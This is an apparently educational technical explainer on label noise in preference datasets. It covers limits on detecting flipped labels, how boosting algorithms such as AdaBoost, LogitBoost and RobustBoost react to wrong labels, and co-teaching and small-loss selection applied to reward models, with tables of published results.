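A developer who finds a contradicted pair wants to know whether the model or the label is wrong. A useful starting point is a case where the model can't be wrong.

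Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe labelling in two steps. An annotator first forms a preference, choosing response A with the Bradley–Terry probability p. Then a distraction, a slip or deliberate tampering may flip the record, with probability ε. The chance that the dataset records A as the winner is therefore

(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p).

They let ε differ from pair to pair, since long responses, for example, are more tiring to compare and may cause more slips.

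Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, work out the best anyone could do at detecting such a flip from one label. They assume that we know d, the true difference between the two responses' scores, and that the label was equally likely to be recorded faithfully or flipped. We see the label and have to guess which happened.

If the label is faithful, it favours the higher-scored response with probability σ(|d|). If it has been flipped, it favours that response with probability 1 − σ(|d|). The best strategy is to call the label flipped when it favours the lower-scored response and faithful otherwise. This fails in two situations: a faithful annotator preferred the lower-scored response, or an annotator preferred it and a flip then hid the fact. Both have probability 1 − σ(|d|), so the lowest possible error rate is

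1 / (1 + exp|d|).

The third column below gives this limit. The last column replaces the assumption of equal probabilities with a 10% rate of flipped labels, which is closer to most estimates for real datasets.

| True score difference | People who prefer the higher-scored response | Lowest possible error rate | Chance that a contradicting label is flipped, if 10% of all labels are |
|---|---|---|---|
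| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 4.7% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 94% |

If two scores differ by 0.5, we are wrong 38% of the time even when we know both scores exactly, compared with 50% for random guessing. If they differ by 5, we are almost always right.

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. When a label favours the lower-scored response, the odds that it is flipped are the overall odds of a flip, here 1 to 9, multiplied by exp|d|. A flip is more likely than not only when |d| exceeds log 9, or about 2.2. Below that, the most accurate policy is to flag nothing, which is right 90% of the time but finds no flips.

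### A minority label can be sound

Suppose 100 careful people compare two answers whose scores differ by 0.5. About 62 will choose the higher-scored answer and 38 the other. If the dataset keeps only one person's vote, there is a 38% chance that the vote will contradict the scores. Such a vote doesn't count as a wrong label, because the person would make the same choice after a second look, or might reasonably choose either answer if the two are nearly equal.

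Removing or reversing these minority labels would also damage the reward model. Luo and colleagues point out that a model learns which response is better from clear-cut pairs, and how large the differences are from close pairs. A 62–38 split corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. If a developer reverses the 38 dissenting labels, all the labels will agree, and the model will learn that the difference is large.

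The table supports suspecting the labels that a model strongly contradicts, but only if the model's scores are close to the true ones. In that case, the DPO loss gives more weight to a label as the evidence against it grows. A pair with a margin of −0.5 has a 15% chance of a flipped label and gets a weight of 0.62, while a pair with a margin of −5 has a 94% chance and gets a weight of 0.99.

### What it would take to find every flip

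Luo and colleagues then ask when someone could find every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs with one annotation each. The chance of misjudging a pair is at most exp(−|d|), so if all pairs have the same difference, the expected number of misjudged pairs is at most n·exp(−|d|). This bound is below one only when |d| is larger than log n.

Under their theorem, if every true difference is at least (1 + δ)·log n, for some fixed δ above zero, the best test finds every flip with probability approaching 1 as the dataset grows. If instead a fixed share of the pairs has differences below some constant, the probability that any method finds every flip approaches zero. For just twenty pairs with a difference of 1, the chance of judging all of them correctly is 0.73^20, or about 0.2%.

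For the 170,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, log n is about 12. If two responses' scores differed by that much, only about six people in a million would prefer the lower-scored one. Even the pair about the singer's home address had a mean margin of only 9.16 across ten reward models. No realistic preference dataset consists entirely of pairs with margins of about 12 or more.

Finding every flip is a demanding goal, though, and a developer can do a lot of good without reaching it. Under the equal-odds assumption, the best test would misjudge only about 67 of 10,000 pairs with a true difference of 5.

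These results depend on several assumptions:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labels are independent of one another once the true differences are known.
- Each label is either faithful or fully flipped. Luo and colleagues note that a single label can't pin down anything in between, such as an annotator who is right 80% of the time on a given pair.
- Flipped and faithful labels are equally likely beforehand. The error formula and the negative half of the theorem use this assumption, but the positive half doesn't need it.
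- The true differences are known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from the same labels that may be flipped.

The last assumption is the most generous. Reversing every label and every judgment about which labels to trust would fit the data equally well, so a method has to assume from the start that most labels are sound. Even a sound majority may not be enough. Luo and colleagues' method, which reweights or reverses suspicious labels, starts from an ordinary DPO model. They describe how a minority of flipped labels that follow a pattern can bias that first model, which keeps the method near the biased ranking and makes sound labels look flipped.

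The limit covers only what can be learned from the label itself, so other evidence can improve on it. If an annotator answered in two seconds or often contradicts colleagues, there is reason to expect a flipped label before anyone looks at the scores.

### When more votes help

A similar conclusion holds in the general theory of label noise, which does not assume Bradley–Terry preferences. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) prove that when the rate of label errors varies between examples, no method can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the average noise rate without clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Ordinary training that ignores the noise achieves the best possible guarantee of this kind.

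Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give a simple example of two cases that single labels can't distinguish. In one case, the right answer is always A, and 30% of labels are wrong. In the other, the right answer is A 70% of the time, and labels are wrong 10% of the time when it is A and 23% of the time when it is B. Labels favour A 70% of the time in both cases, so even knowing that rate exactly wouldn't show which case is true.

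Three labels per pair can distinguish the two cases. If three annotators independently report on the same right answer, they will all agree 37% of the time in the case with 30% errors and 65% of the time in the other. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three independent, informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates, and Nguyen and colleagues also arrive at three for a choice between two options. These proofs assume that we know how often each combination of votes occurs, which takes many similar examples to estimate, so they don't imply that three votes on a single pair will show which vote is wrong.

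They also assume that the annotators are reporting on one shared answer, but on a contested pair each annotator has a separate preference. If 70% of people prefer A and nobody makes a mistake, all three votes will agree 37% of the time, just as often as when A is right and 30% of labels are wrong. Even a hundred votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because each vote is an independent 70–30 draw in both. Separating error from taste requires asking the annotators to reconsider or explain their choices.

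Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, did this for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items, many of them ambiguous, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors by this test, leaving 749 valid labels, an average of 1.5 per item.

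The researchers then tested automatic ways to find the errors. They scored each method by average precision, which is about 15 for a random ranking of the labels and 100 for a perfect one. Ranking labels by how little probability a small language model gave them during training scored 23. Most false alarms near the top of such rankings were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. Counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label scored 41, and using the model's probabilities to break ties raised the score to 50.

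## What happened when boosting concentrated on its hardest examples?

Researchers gave extra weight to hard examples in boosting long before anyone trained a language model on preference pairs. Boosting combines many crude classifiers into an accurate one by training each new classifier mainly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced AdaBoost, the best-known version. AdaBoost sorts single examples into two classes instead of comparing responses, but it weights examples much like the methods above, and researchers have closely measured how wrong labels affect it.

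### How AdaBoost moves the weight

Each example has a label of +1 or −1. AdaBoost starts with equal weights that add up to 1, then repeats four steps:

1. Train a simple classifier on the weighted examples. It only has to do better than guessing.
2. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. The total is its weighted error, ε.
3. Give the classifier a vote of size α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that a more accurate classifier counts for more.
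4. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by e^α and the weight of each example it got right by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

The final classifier adds up all the votes and takes the sign of the total.

Suppose there are ten examples, each with a weight of 0.10, and one has the wrong label. The first classifier learns the true pattern, so its predictions match every label except the wrong one. Its weighted error is 0.10, and its vote is ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10. Boosting then multiplies the mislabelled example's weight by e^1.10 ≈ 3, raising it to 0.30, and divides the other nine weights by 3, lowering them to 0.033 each, or 0.30 in total. After rescaling, the mislabelled example has 50% of the weight and each of the others has 5.6%.

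The update always puts half the weight on the last classifier's mistakes. CUHK's *Notes 15*, lecture notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, explain that this makes the old classifier no better than a coin flip, so the next one has to contribute something new. In this example, the only new thing to learn is the wrong label. Any classifier that disagrees with that label has a weighted error of at least 50%, so the second classifier has to agree with it.

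Suppose the second classifier does this but, in doing so, gets two correctly labelled examples wrong. Its weighted error is 11% and its vote is 1.04, which almost cancels the first classifier's vote of 1.10 on the three examples where they differ. The combined classifier still gives the true answer on all ten, but its lead is only 0.06 on those three, which now hold 78% of the weight.

AdaBoost in effect minimises the sum of e^(−m), where the margin m is the label multiplied by the total vote. Before rescaling, an example's weight is also e^(−m), so an example at a margin of −2 has 55 times the weight of one at +2. The ratio is 7 for a plain reward model and 221 for a focal factor with γ = 2. But AdaBoost's weights have no upper limit. At a margin of −5, the weight is 148 under AdaBoost and about 1 under each of the other two.

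### Dietterich's test with wrong labels

Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, found that boosting was the most accurate of the three methods when labels were clean but the least accurate when many were wrong. All three methods combined decision trees, which classify an example through a series of tests on its features. Bagging trained each of 200 trees on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. Randomization also used 200 trees, but chose at random among the 20 best tests at each branch. AdaBoost, the boosting method, used up to 100 trees.

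On 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on eight, worse on one and tied on the rest. Dietterich then took nine datasets on which at least two of the methods had differed and changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. The table gives AdaBoost's wins, losses and ties on these nine.

| Wrong labels added | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
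|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

Adding 5% wrong labels was enough to reverse AdaBoost's result against bagging. At 20%, AdaBoost lost to a single tree on six of the nine datasets. Individual wins and losses are less certain than the trend, because Dietterich's significance test is known to produce too many false positives.

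Dietterich also tracked the weights on a dataset called sick, in which 560 of the 2,800 training examples were mislabelled. The mislabelled examples made up 20% of the data but soon held half the weight, so their average weight was about four times that of the correctly labelled examples.

AdaBoost's update gives the flipped examples half the total weight whenever the latest tree matches the true labels, so a half share is not in itself a sign of failure. But the next tree then trains on weighted data in which the true pattern is right only half the time. It can beat guessing only by finding something the flipped examples have in common, and because Dietterich flipped them at random, anything they share is a coincidence. This would explain why many of the individual trees had error rates near 45%.

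Bagging may have handled label errors better because each random draw leaves out about 37% of the examples, including some mislabelled ones. Dietterich offered this explanation but did not test it.

### The Long–Servedio theorem

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that limiting the weights on hard examples, as LogitBoost does, doesn't solve the problem of random label noise. AdaBoost's unlimited weights had seemed an obvious cause, and other researchers had already designed boosters that weight hard examples less heavily. LogitBoost minimises ln(1 + e^(−m)), the same as the reward-model loss −log σ(m), so its weights never exceed 1.

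Their theorem covers boosters that minimise the sum of some function φ(m) over the examples, where m is an example's margin. The function must be convex, meaning its slope never decreases as m grows. It must also never increase, have a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and approach zero for large margins. AdaBoost's and LogitBoost's functions both meet these conditions.

For any such φ, and any noise rate η between 0 and ½, there is a set of four examples with these two properties:

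- A weighted vote of two base classifiers gets all four right, with a margin above some positive number.
- If each label is flipped with probability η, the vote that minimises the expected value of φ gets two of the four wrong.

Stopping early does not help, because the booster reaches the bad solution in its first round on a rotated copy of the same points. Limiting the total size of the votes does not help either, because the error can then come arbitrarily close to one half on other small datasets. Long and Servedio built the data to suit each φ and η, so the theorem shows that these boosters can fail badly at any noise rate, but not that they usually do.

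### Four points in a plane

The construction uses points (x, y) in a plane, and the two base classifiers simply return x and y. Their weighted vote is the score a·x + b·y, and the predicted label is its sign. All four points have the true label +1:

- one "large-margin" point at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two "penalizers", both at (γ, −γ)

Here γ is a small positive number. Any vote with a > 0 and b = 0 gets every point right.

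With the logistic loss, γ = 0.02, and 10% of labels flipped, the ideal score for each point is ln 9, or about 2.2, because σ(2.2) is 90%, the share of its labels that are positive. With b = 0, the booster would need a = 110 to give the three small points that score. But the large-margin point would then score 110, and each of its flipped copies would have a loss of 110. Since a tenth of the copies are flipped, the average loss at that point would be 11, compared with 0.33 at a score of 2.2.

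The flipped copies therefore keep a down to about 2.5, which gives the small points a score of only 0.05 if b is zero. Raising b is a cheaper way to reduce the loss. It lifts the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's, and there are only two penalizers, so at first the total loss falls. It keeps falling after the penalizers' scores have dropped below zero. The minimum is near a = 2.5 and b = 9.3:

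| Point | Score at the minimum | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | 2.45 | Right |
| Puller | 0.98 | Right |
| Each penalizer | −0.14 | Wrong |

The average loss at this minimum is 0.561. The best vote with b = 0, which gets every point right, has an average loss of 0.587. A booster that minimises this loss perfectly therefore ends up with the worse classifier.

### Why a limit on the weights is not enough

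At the minimum, a flipped copy of the large-margin point has a margin of −2.45 and a weight of 0.92, while a correctly labelled copy has a margin of +2.45 and a weight of 0.08. There are nine correct copies for every flipped one, but the flipped copies have more total weight, 0.092 against 0.071.

Capping the weight of misclassified examples at 1 doesn't prevent this, because the weight of correctly classified examples shrinks towards zero. An example misclassified with a score of size s gets e^s times the weight of one classified correctly with a score of the same size, and this ratio grows without limit. Any φ that meets the theorem's conditions has the same problem. Its slope must flatten out on the correct side of zero, while convexity keeps it at least as steep on the wrong side as at zero, so an example never loses weight by moving further to the wrong side.

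Gentler weights helped a little when Long and Servedio tried a larger version of the problem, with 21 two-valued features and 10% flipped labels. A simple majority vote of the features recovers every true label, but over 100 datasets the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a booster that caps its weights at 1.

The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, where m is the margin, gives every example the same weight, however hard it is, and random label flips don't change which classifier minimizes it. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a set of clean, separable points on which that classifier gets half the data wrong, though the paper notes that the loss has done reasonably well on natural data. The failure occurs because the loss rewards a larger margin on an example that is already right as much as progress on one that is wrong,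 so gains on easy examples can outweigh errors on hard ones. Some emphasis on hard examples is therefore useful, even though it also gives flipped labels more influence.

### Is the linear model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that most readers drew the wrong lesson from the theorem, and that the failure comes from limiting the classifier to a weighted sum of fixed features. Their booster follows the same procedure with the same kinds of convex loss, but can also build decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's noisy points, the linear version got half the true labels wrong when γ was small. The trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the best possible prediction at every noise level tested.

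These points are easy for a tree to classify correctly because all four true labels are +1. A tree with no splits that predicts "90% positive" for everything gets them all right. Mansour and colleagues note that their booster finds this answer in a single step. A linear vote would find it too if we added a constant to the score.

The construction is easy to repair, though, by adding a mirror image of each point on the other side of the origin, with the opposite label. By symmetry, the best constant is then zero, and the linear vote again gets half the points wrong. A tree now needs one split, on whether x is positive, and still classifies every point correctly.

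The theorem therefore holds for linear models, with or without a constant, but not for models that can score each kind of example separately. Long and Servedio anticipated this exception. Their proof forces the booster to choose between many errors with a small loss and a few with a large loss, and they observed that an unrestricted model could make the loss equally small for every error. They also pointed to boosters based on branching programs, which can tolerate random label flips.

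A flexible model's advantage is less certain on real data. In the four-point problem, each point has nine correct labels for every flipped one. A real dataset often has only one label per example, and a model that can score every example separately can also memorise each wrong label. Mansour and colleagues don't address this problem, because they train on every point that exists and so never test on new ones. In Dietterich's experiments, AdaBoost did badly with 20% wrong labels even though it combined full decision trees, which are flexible models.

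### Boosters that give up on some examples

Yoav Freund, one of AdaBoost's inventors, dropped convexity instead. His 1995 Boost-by-Majority algorithm fixes the number of rounds in advance. If an example is so badly misclassified late in training that the remaining rounds probably can't correct it, the algorithm reduces its weight. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) describes this as giving up on the example.

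BrownBoost, from 2001, replaces the fixed number of rounds with a clock that advances by varying amounts. The developer chooses a target error rate, roughly the share of examples the booster may leave misclassified. With a target of zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

The 2009 paper introduced RobustBoost, which tries to get as many examples as possible past a target margin θ. Its weights follow a bell curve:

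weight = exp(−(m − μ)² / (2s²)).

The centre μ and the width s change during training. In Freund's first experiment, the curve starts about 2.5 wide and centred on a negative margin, so misclassified examples get the most weight. By the end it is 0.1 wide and centred on θ. Examples with margins far above or below θ then have almost no weight. This differs greatly from AdaBoost, where the most badly misclassified example always has the greatest weight.

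Freund tested RobustBoost on the 21-feature problem with 10% flipped labels. Measured against the true labels, AdaBoost misclassified 24.3% of the training examples and LogitBoost 22.6%, while RobustBoost misclassified 5.5% with θ = 0 and 0.9% with θ = 0.2. LogitBoost separated the large-margin points and pullers well but misclassified about half the penalizers, as we would expect from the theorem.

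Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, repeated the comparison with more noise and measured errors on new examples. These are the error rates against the true labels:

| Flipped labels | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
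| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

The gaps were smaller on a version of the problem with wider margins, where AdaBoost's error at 30% noise was 12% and RobustBoost's was 3%.

The differences were smaller still on real data. Cheamanunkul and colleagues used a set of satellite images to measure the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 20% of labels flipped and 1,126 training examples, that chance was 94.6% for AdaBoost and 96.6% for RobustBoost. With clean labels and 4,504 examples, AdaBoost was slightly ahead, at 98.3% against 97.6%. LogitBoost also beat both non-convex boosters in that clean comparison, although Cheamanunkul and colleagues write in the paper's text that both were significantly better than LogitBoost in every setting.

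These boosters also need a good estimate of the noise rate. On the synthetic data with 30% flipped labels, both BrownBoost and RobustBoost misclassified 28% of the training examples when the target error was 28%, but the error fell to zero when the target was 32%. Cheamanunkul and colleagues suggest starting with a target of zero and raising it slightly whenever training stalls.

Giving up on badly misclassified examples works well here because large-margin points with flipped labels end up far on the wrong side of the boundary, while hard examples with correct labels stay near it. But the same weighting could discount the pairs that would correct the earlier reward model, which ranked the arithmetic pairs backwards. FocalPO, which reduces the weight of misranked pairs in DPO, carries a similar risk.

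### What carries over to reward models

The theorem applies directly to a simple kind of reward model, in which a developer freezes a language model and trains only a final linear layer to turn its internal features into a score. The margin is then a weighted sum of the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. A constant added to the score cancels out, so it can't help. This is Long and Servedio's setting, with each pair as a point and the feature differences as its coordinates. For any rate of random flips, there are possible preference datasets on which such a model would rank half the pairs wrongly, even though other weights would rank them all correctly.

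The theorem doesn't cover training the whole network, which is what developers usually do. A large network can change its features as well as the weights on them, so it may be able to raise the scores of obvious winners without disturbing the harder comparisons. This flexibility makes the failure in the four-point example less likely, but it also makes it easier for the network to memorise wrong labels.

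Developers often train for a single pass, which removes another part of AdaBoost's problem. AdaBoost reused the same 2,800 examples every round, so it could keep raising the weight of a label that no tree had fit. In a single pass, each pair affects the model only once, with a weight that depends on what the model has learned from earlier pairs. Repeatedly scoring the whole dataset and resampling the pairs with the highest loss would be much closer to AdaBoost.

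Even in a single pass, wrong labels gain weight as the model improves. Suppose 10% of the labels on a group of obvious pairs are flipped. Once the model separates those pairs by 2.2 points, the flipped labels have as much total weight as the correct ones, and the model stops becoming more confident. With a focal factor of γ = 2, it reaches that balance at only 0.8 points, when it gives the better response a probability of 69%. The model still ranks these pairs correctly, but its lower confidence can matter for harder pairs that depend on the same features, just as the small points in the plane depended on a.

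The failure also depends on which labels are wrong. In the four-point example, it disappears if we remove the flips from the large-margin point and leave them on the other three. The booster can then set a to 110 and b to 0, which gives each small point its ideal score and adds no loss at the large-margin point. Errors only on close pairs should therefore do less of this kind of damage than careless clicks on obvious ones, such as the HH-RLHF label that preferred "That's a tough one." to sensible advice about studying.

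The theorem also assumes that most labels at every point are right. If 60% of annotators prefer a confident made-up answer to an honest "I don't know", a more flexible network won't help, and a booster like RobustBoost would be more likely to stop trying to fit the 40% of labels that were right.

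## Does training only on low-loss examples protect a neural network from wrong labels?

RobustBoost stops trying to fit examples that it still gets badly wrong late in training. Small-loss selection similarly trains a neural network, at each step, only on the examples it currently fits best. This excludes wrong labels only if they have higher losses than correct ones, but a large network can eventually memorise almost any label. The method therefore relies on the network learning the correct labels first.

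### Networks fit common patterns first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones in two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). Accuracy on separate validation images peaked while the networks still fitted many of the training labels badly, then fell as they went on to fit the random labels.

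A likely reason is that correct labels reinforce one another. The label on one photograph of a frog changes the network in much the same way as the labels on thousands of other frogs. A random label gets no such reinforcement, so the network has to store it separately. Arpit and colleagues also counted the validation images whose predicted class would flip after a change too small for a person to notice. The count rose sharply when the networks began to fit the random labels, which suggests that memorising them took a more complicated decision boundary.

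*Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same rise and fall in test accuracy with several network designs, optimisers and batch sizes.

But networks learn common patterns before rare ones, which only partly separates correct labels from wrong ones. When Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks for a single pass over real data, the networks consistently got some images right and others wrong. The difficult images still had their original labels, so a high loss early in training can mean only that an image is unusual. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* that networks also fit some wrong labels early, so stopping at the peak doesn't remove all of their influence.

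### How co-teaching works

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks of the same design, starting from different random weights. For each batch of examples, they do the following:

1. Compute every example's loss under both networks.
2. List the examples with the lowest losses under each network.
3. Train each network on the other network's list.

The share of the batch that goes on each list is

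R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T / T_k, 1).

T is the current epoch, or pass through the data. The share dropped grows steadily until epoch T_k, which Han and colleagues set to 10, and then stays at τ, which they set to the known share of wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels, each list contains 90% of the batch in epoch 5 and 80% from epoch 10 onwards. The networks can safely train on nearly everything at the start because they haven't yet begun to memorise.

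Suppose a batch after epoch 10 has ten images, two of them with wrong labels, so each list has eight:

| Image | Label | Loss under network A | Loss under network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Right | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 8, an unusual photograph | Right | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 9 | Wrong | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | Wrong | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Network A has begun to memorise the wrong label on image 9, so its list includes image 9 and leaves out images 8 and 10. Network B's list leaves out images 9 and 10. If each network trained on its own list, A would train on image 9 again, which would lower its loss on that image further and make the image even more likely to be on A's next list.

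After the exchange, A trains on the eight correct labels and B trains on the wrong one. This doesn't reduce the total damage from the batch, since one network still trains on one wrong label. But A will train on image 9 only if B's loss on it falls far enough to put it on B's list, so a mistake keeps reinforcing itself only if both networks make it.

This works only if the networks memorise different things. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) offers some evidence that they do, concluding that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

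### Results on images

Han and colleagues added two kinds of label noise to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Symmetric noise changes a label to any of the other classes with equal probability. Pair noise always changes it to the same other class, to imitate people who confuse two similar things. They compared co-teaching with standard training and with a version of a method called MentorNet, in which a single network selects its own low-loss examples. These are the test accuracies, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs:

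| Dataset and noise | Standard training | One network selects for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
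| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

With symmetric noise, most of the gain came from selecting low-loss examples, and the second network added only one to three points. The exchange between the networks helped most with pair noise on CIFAR-10, where it added 14 points.

Han and colleagues also tested Decoupling, which focuses on hard cases by training two networks only on examples where their predictions disagree. The labels it selected were no cleaner than those in the dataset as a whole. With pair noise on CIFAR-10, Decoupling reached 48.8% accuracy, slightly below standard training.

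The table understates how well standard training can do, because the network has memorised the wrong labels by the last ten epochs. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) also reports accuracy at the epoch that did best on validation images. With half of CIFAR-10's labels randomised, standard training ended at 55.2% but peaked at 84.9%, almost the same as co-teaching's best of 85.1%. With 40% pair noise, standard training's best was 83.2% and co-teaching's was 78.2%. Selection helped on CIFAR-100, where randomising 40% of the labels gave best scores of 53.0% for standard training and 63.7% for co-teaching. So on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, a developer with a good validation set could get most of the benefit by stopping training before the network memorises the wrong labels.

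### Co-teaching with reward models

Xu and colleagues list selecting examples by loss as one of the three main approaches to unreliable preference data. Selective DPO, covered in the next sections, selects its examples once, before training. *TREND* (2025) extends co-teaching to three reward models for reinforcement learning, where each pair compares two stretches of behaviour rather than two written answers.

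*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests Collaborative Reward Modeling, the closest match to co-teaching, on HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Two reward models exchange their lowest-loss pairs in each batch. Before each epoch, the researchers also sort the pairs from largest margin to smallest, so that both models start with easy ones. The models train for only two epochs, too few for a ten-epoch schedule, and drop a fixed share of each batch throughout.

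They trained models with 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, with and without extra random flips, and scored them on RewardBench:

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model drops its own high-loss pairs | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Sorting only, no pairs dropped | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Exchange only, no sorting | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
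| Exchange and sorting | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

The exchange beat self-selection by about four points, in line with the results on images. It is less clear whether the gains come from removing wrong labels. Standard training did only about two points worse with 40% of the labels flipped, yet the full method gained 11 points with no added flips. Zhang and colleagues attribute that gain to wrong labels already in HH-RLHF. They may be right, since errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones, but sorting the pairs without dropping any also gained seven points.

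The second model also did little to help find the flipped labels. When 40% of the labels were flipped, flipped pairs made up 83% of the highest-loss 40% of pairs with the full method and 78% with a standard reward model.

### When does a low loss mean a correct label?

Gui and colleagues worked out when the assumption behind small-loss selection holds. They assume that each example has one true class and that the chance of a labelling error depends only on that class. Let T(j, k) be the probability that an example of class j gets the label k. A network that minimises the expected loss on the noisy data learns exactly these probabilities. An example labelled k has a loss of −log T(k, k) if the label is right, and −log T(j, k) if its true class is j.

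Correct labels therefore have lower losses than wrong ones when T(k, k) is greater than T(j, k) for every other class j. The right label must also be the most common one within each class, so that the network learns the true classes. Correct labels still have lower losses in an imperfect network if its probabilities are off by less than half the difference between T(k, k) and T(j, k).

This margin for error explains why pair noise is so difficult. With ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, T(k, k) is 0.50 and T(j, k) is 0.06, so the network's probabilities can be off by up to 0.22. With 45% pair noise, the two values are 0.55 and 0.45, so the probabilities can be off by at most 0.05.

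Errors in preference labels resemble pair noise because each pair has only one possible wrong label. If every pair has a 20% chance of being mislabeled, an ideal reward model has a loss of 0.22 on right labels and 1.61 on wrong ones. A real model's probabilities can differ from the ideal by up to 0.30 before a wrong label's loss can be as low as a right one's. At a 40% chance, the ideal losses are 0.51 and 0.92, and the limit falls to 0.10.

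### Errors on close pairs

In real preference data, the chance of an error varies from pair to pair, a case that Gui and colleagues left for future work. Because each pair has only two possible labels, an ideal reward model gives every right label a probability above 50% as long as annotators are right more than half the time on every pair. Right labels then have losses below 0.69 and wrong labels have losses above it, even if the error rate varies between pairs.

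Getting a model close enough to the ideal is difficult. Its probability can be off by 0.45 on an obvious pair with a 5% error rate, but by only 0.05 on a close pair with a 45% error rate, before the wrong label gets the lower loss. And if a made-up claim, stated confidently, fools most annotators, even an ideal model gives the wrong label the lower loss.

Suppose 1,000 pairs include 600 obvious ones, 30 of them with wrong labels, and 400 close ones, where annotators picked the slightly worse response 170 times. The developer correctly estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong and drops the 200 pairs with the highest losses. The reward model is accurate on obvious pairs, but on close pairs its losses don't separate wrong labels from right ones. The dropped pairs will therefore be the 30 mislabelled obvious pairs and 170 close pairs chosen more or less at random. About 72 of those close pairs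 have wrong labels and 98 have right ones.

The remaining 800 pairs still contain about 98 wrong labels, or 12%. If all 200 errors had been on obvious pairs, selection would have removed nearly all of them. Selection works best against careless mistakes and does almost nothing to clean up the close pairs.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that preference errors depend on the example because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. They flipped some training labels in three datasets and trained small networks to predict whether a single response had an above-average rating. Co-teaching explained only slightly more of the variation in the true labels than standard training did: 12% versus 9% on HelpSteer, 42% versus 40% on UltraFeedback, and 67% versus 64% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

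Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, reached 31%, 46% and 77%. It also drops a set share of the data, but takes into account whether each label fits the model's predictions for similar responses. A label that breaks a local pattern is easier to spot than one that merely has a high loss. They acknowledge that the method could fail when the errors follow a consistent pattern.

### How much should a developer drop?

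In most of these experiments, the researchers added the noise themselves and knew how much there was. Han and colleagues tested what happens when co-teaching drops the wrong amount, using MNIST:

| Share dropped, compared with the true noise rate | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Pair 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 94.9% | 75.9% | 66.7% |
| Three-quarters | 96.3% | 82.0% | 77.9% |
| Equal | 97.3% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
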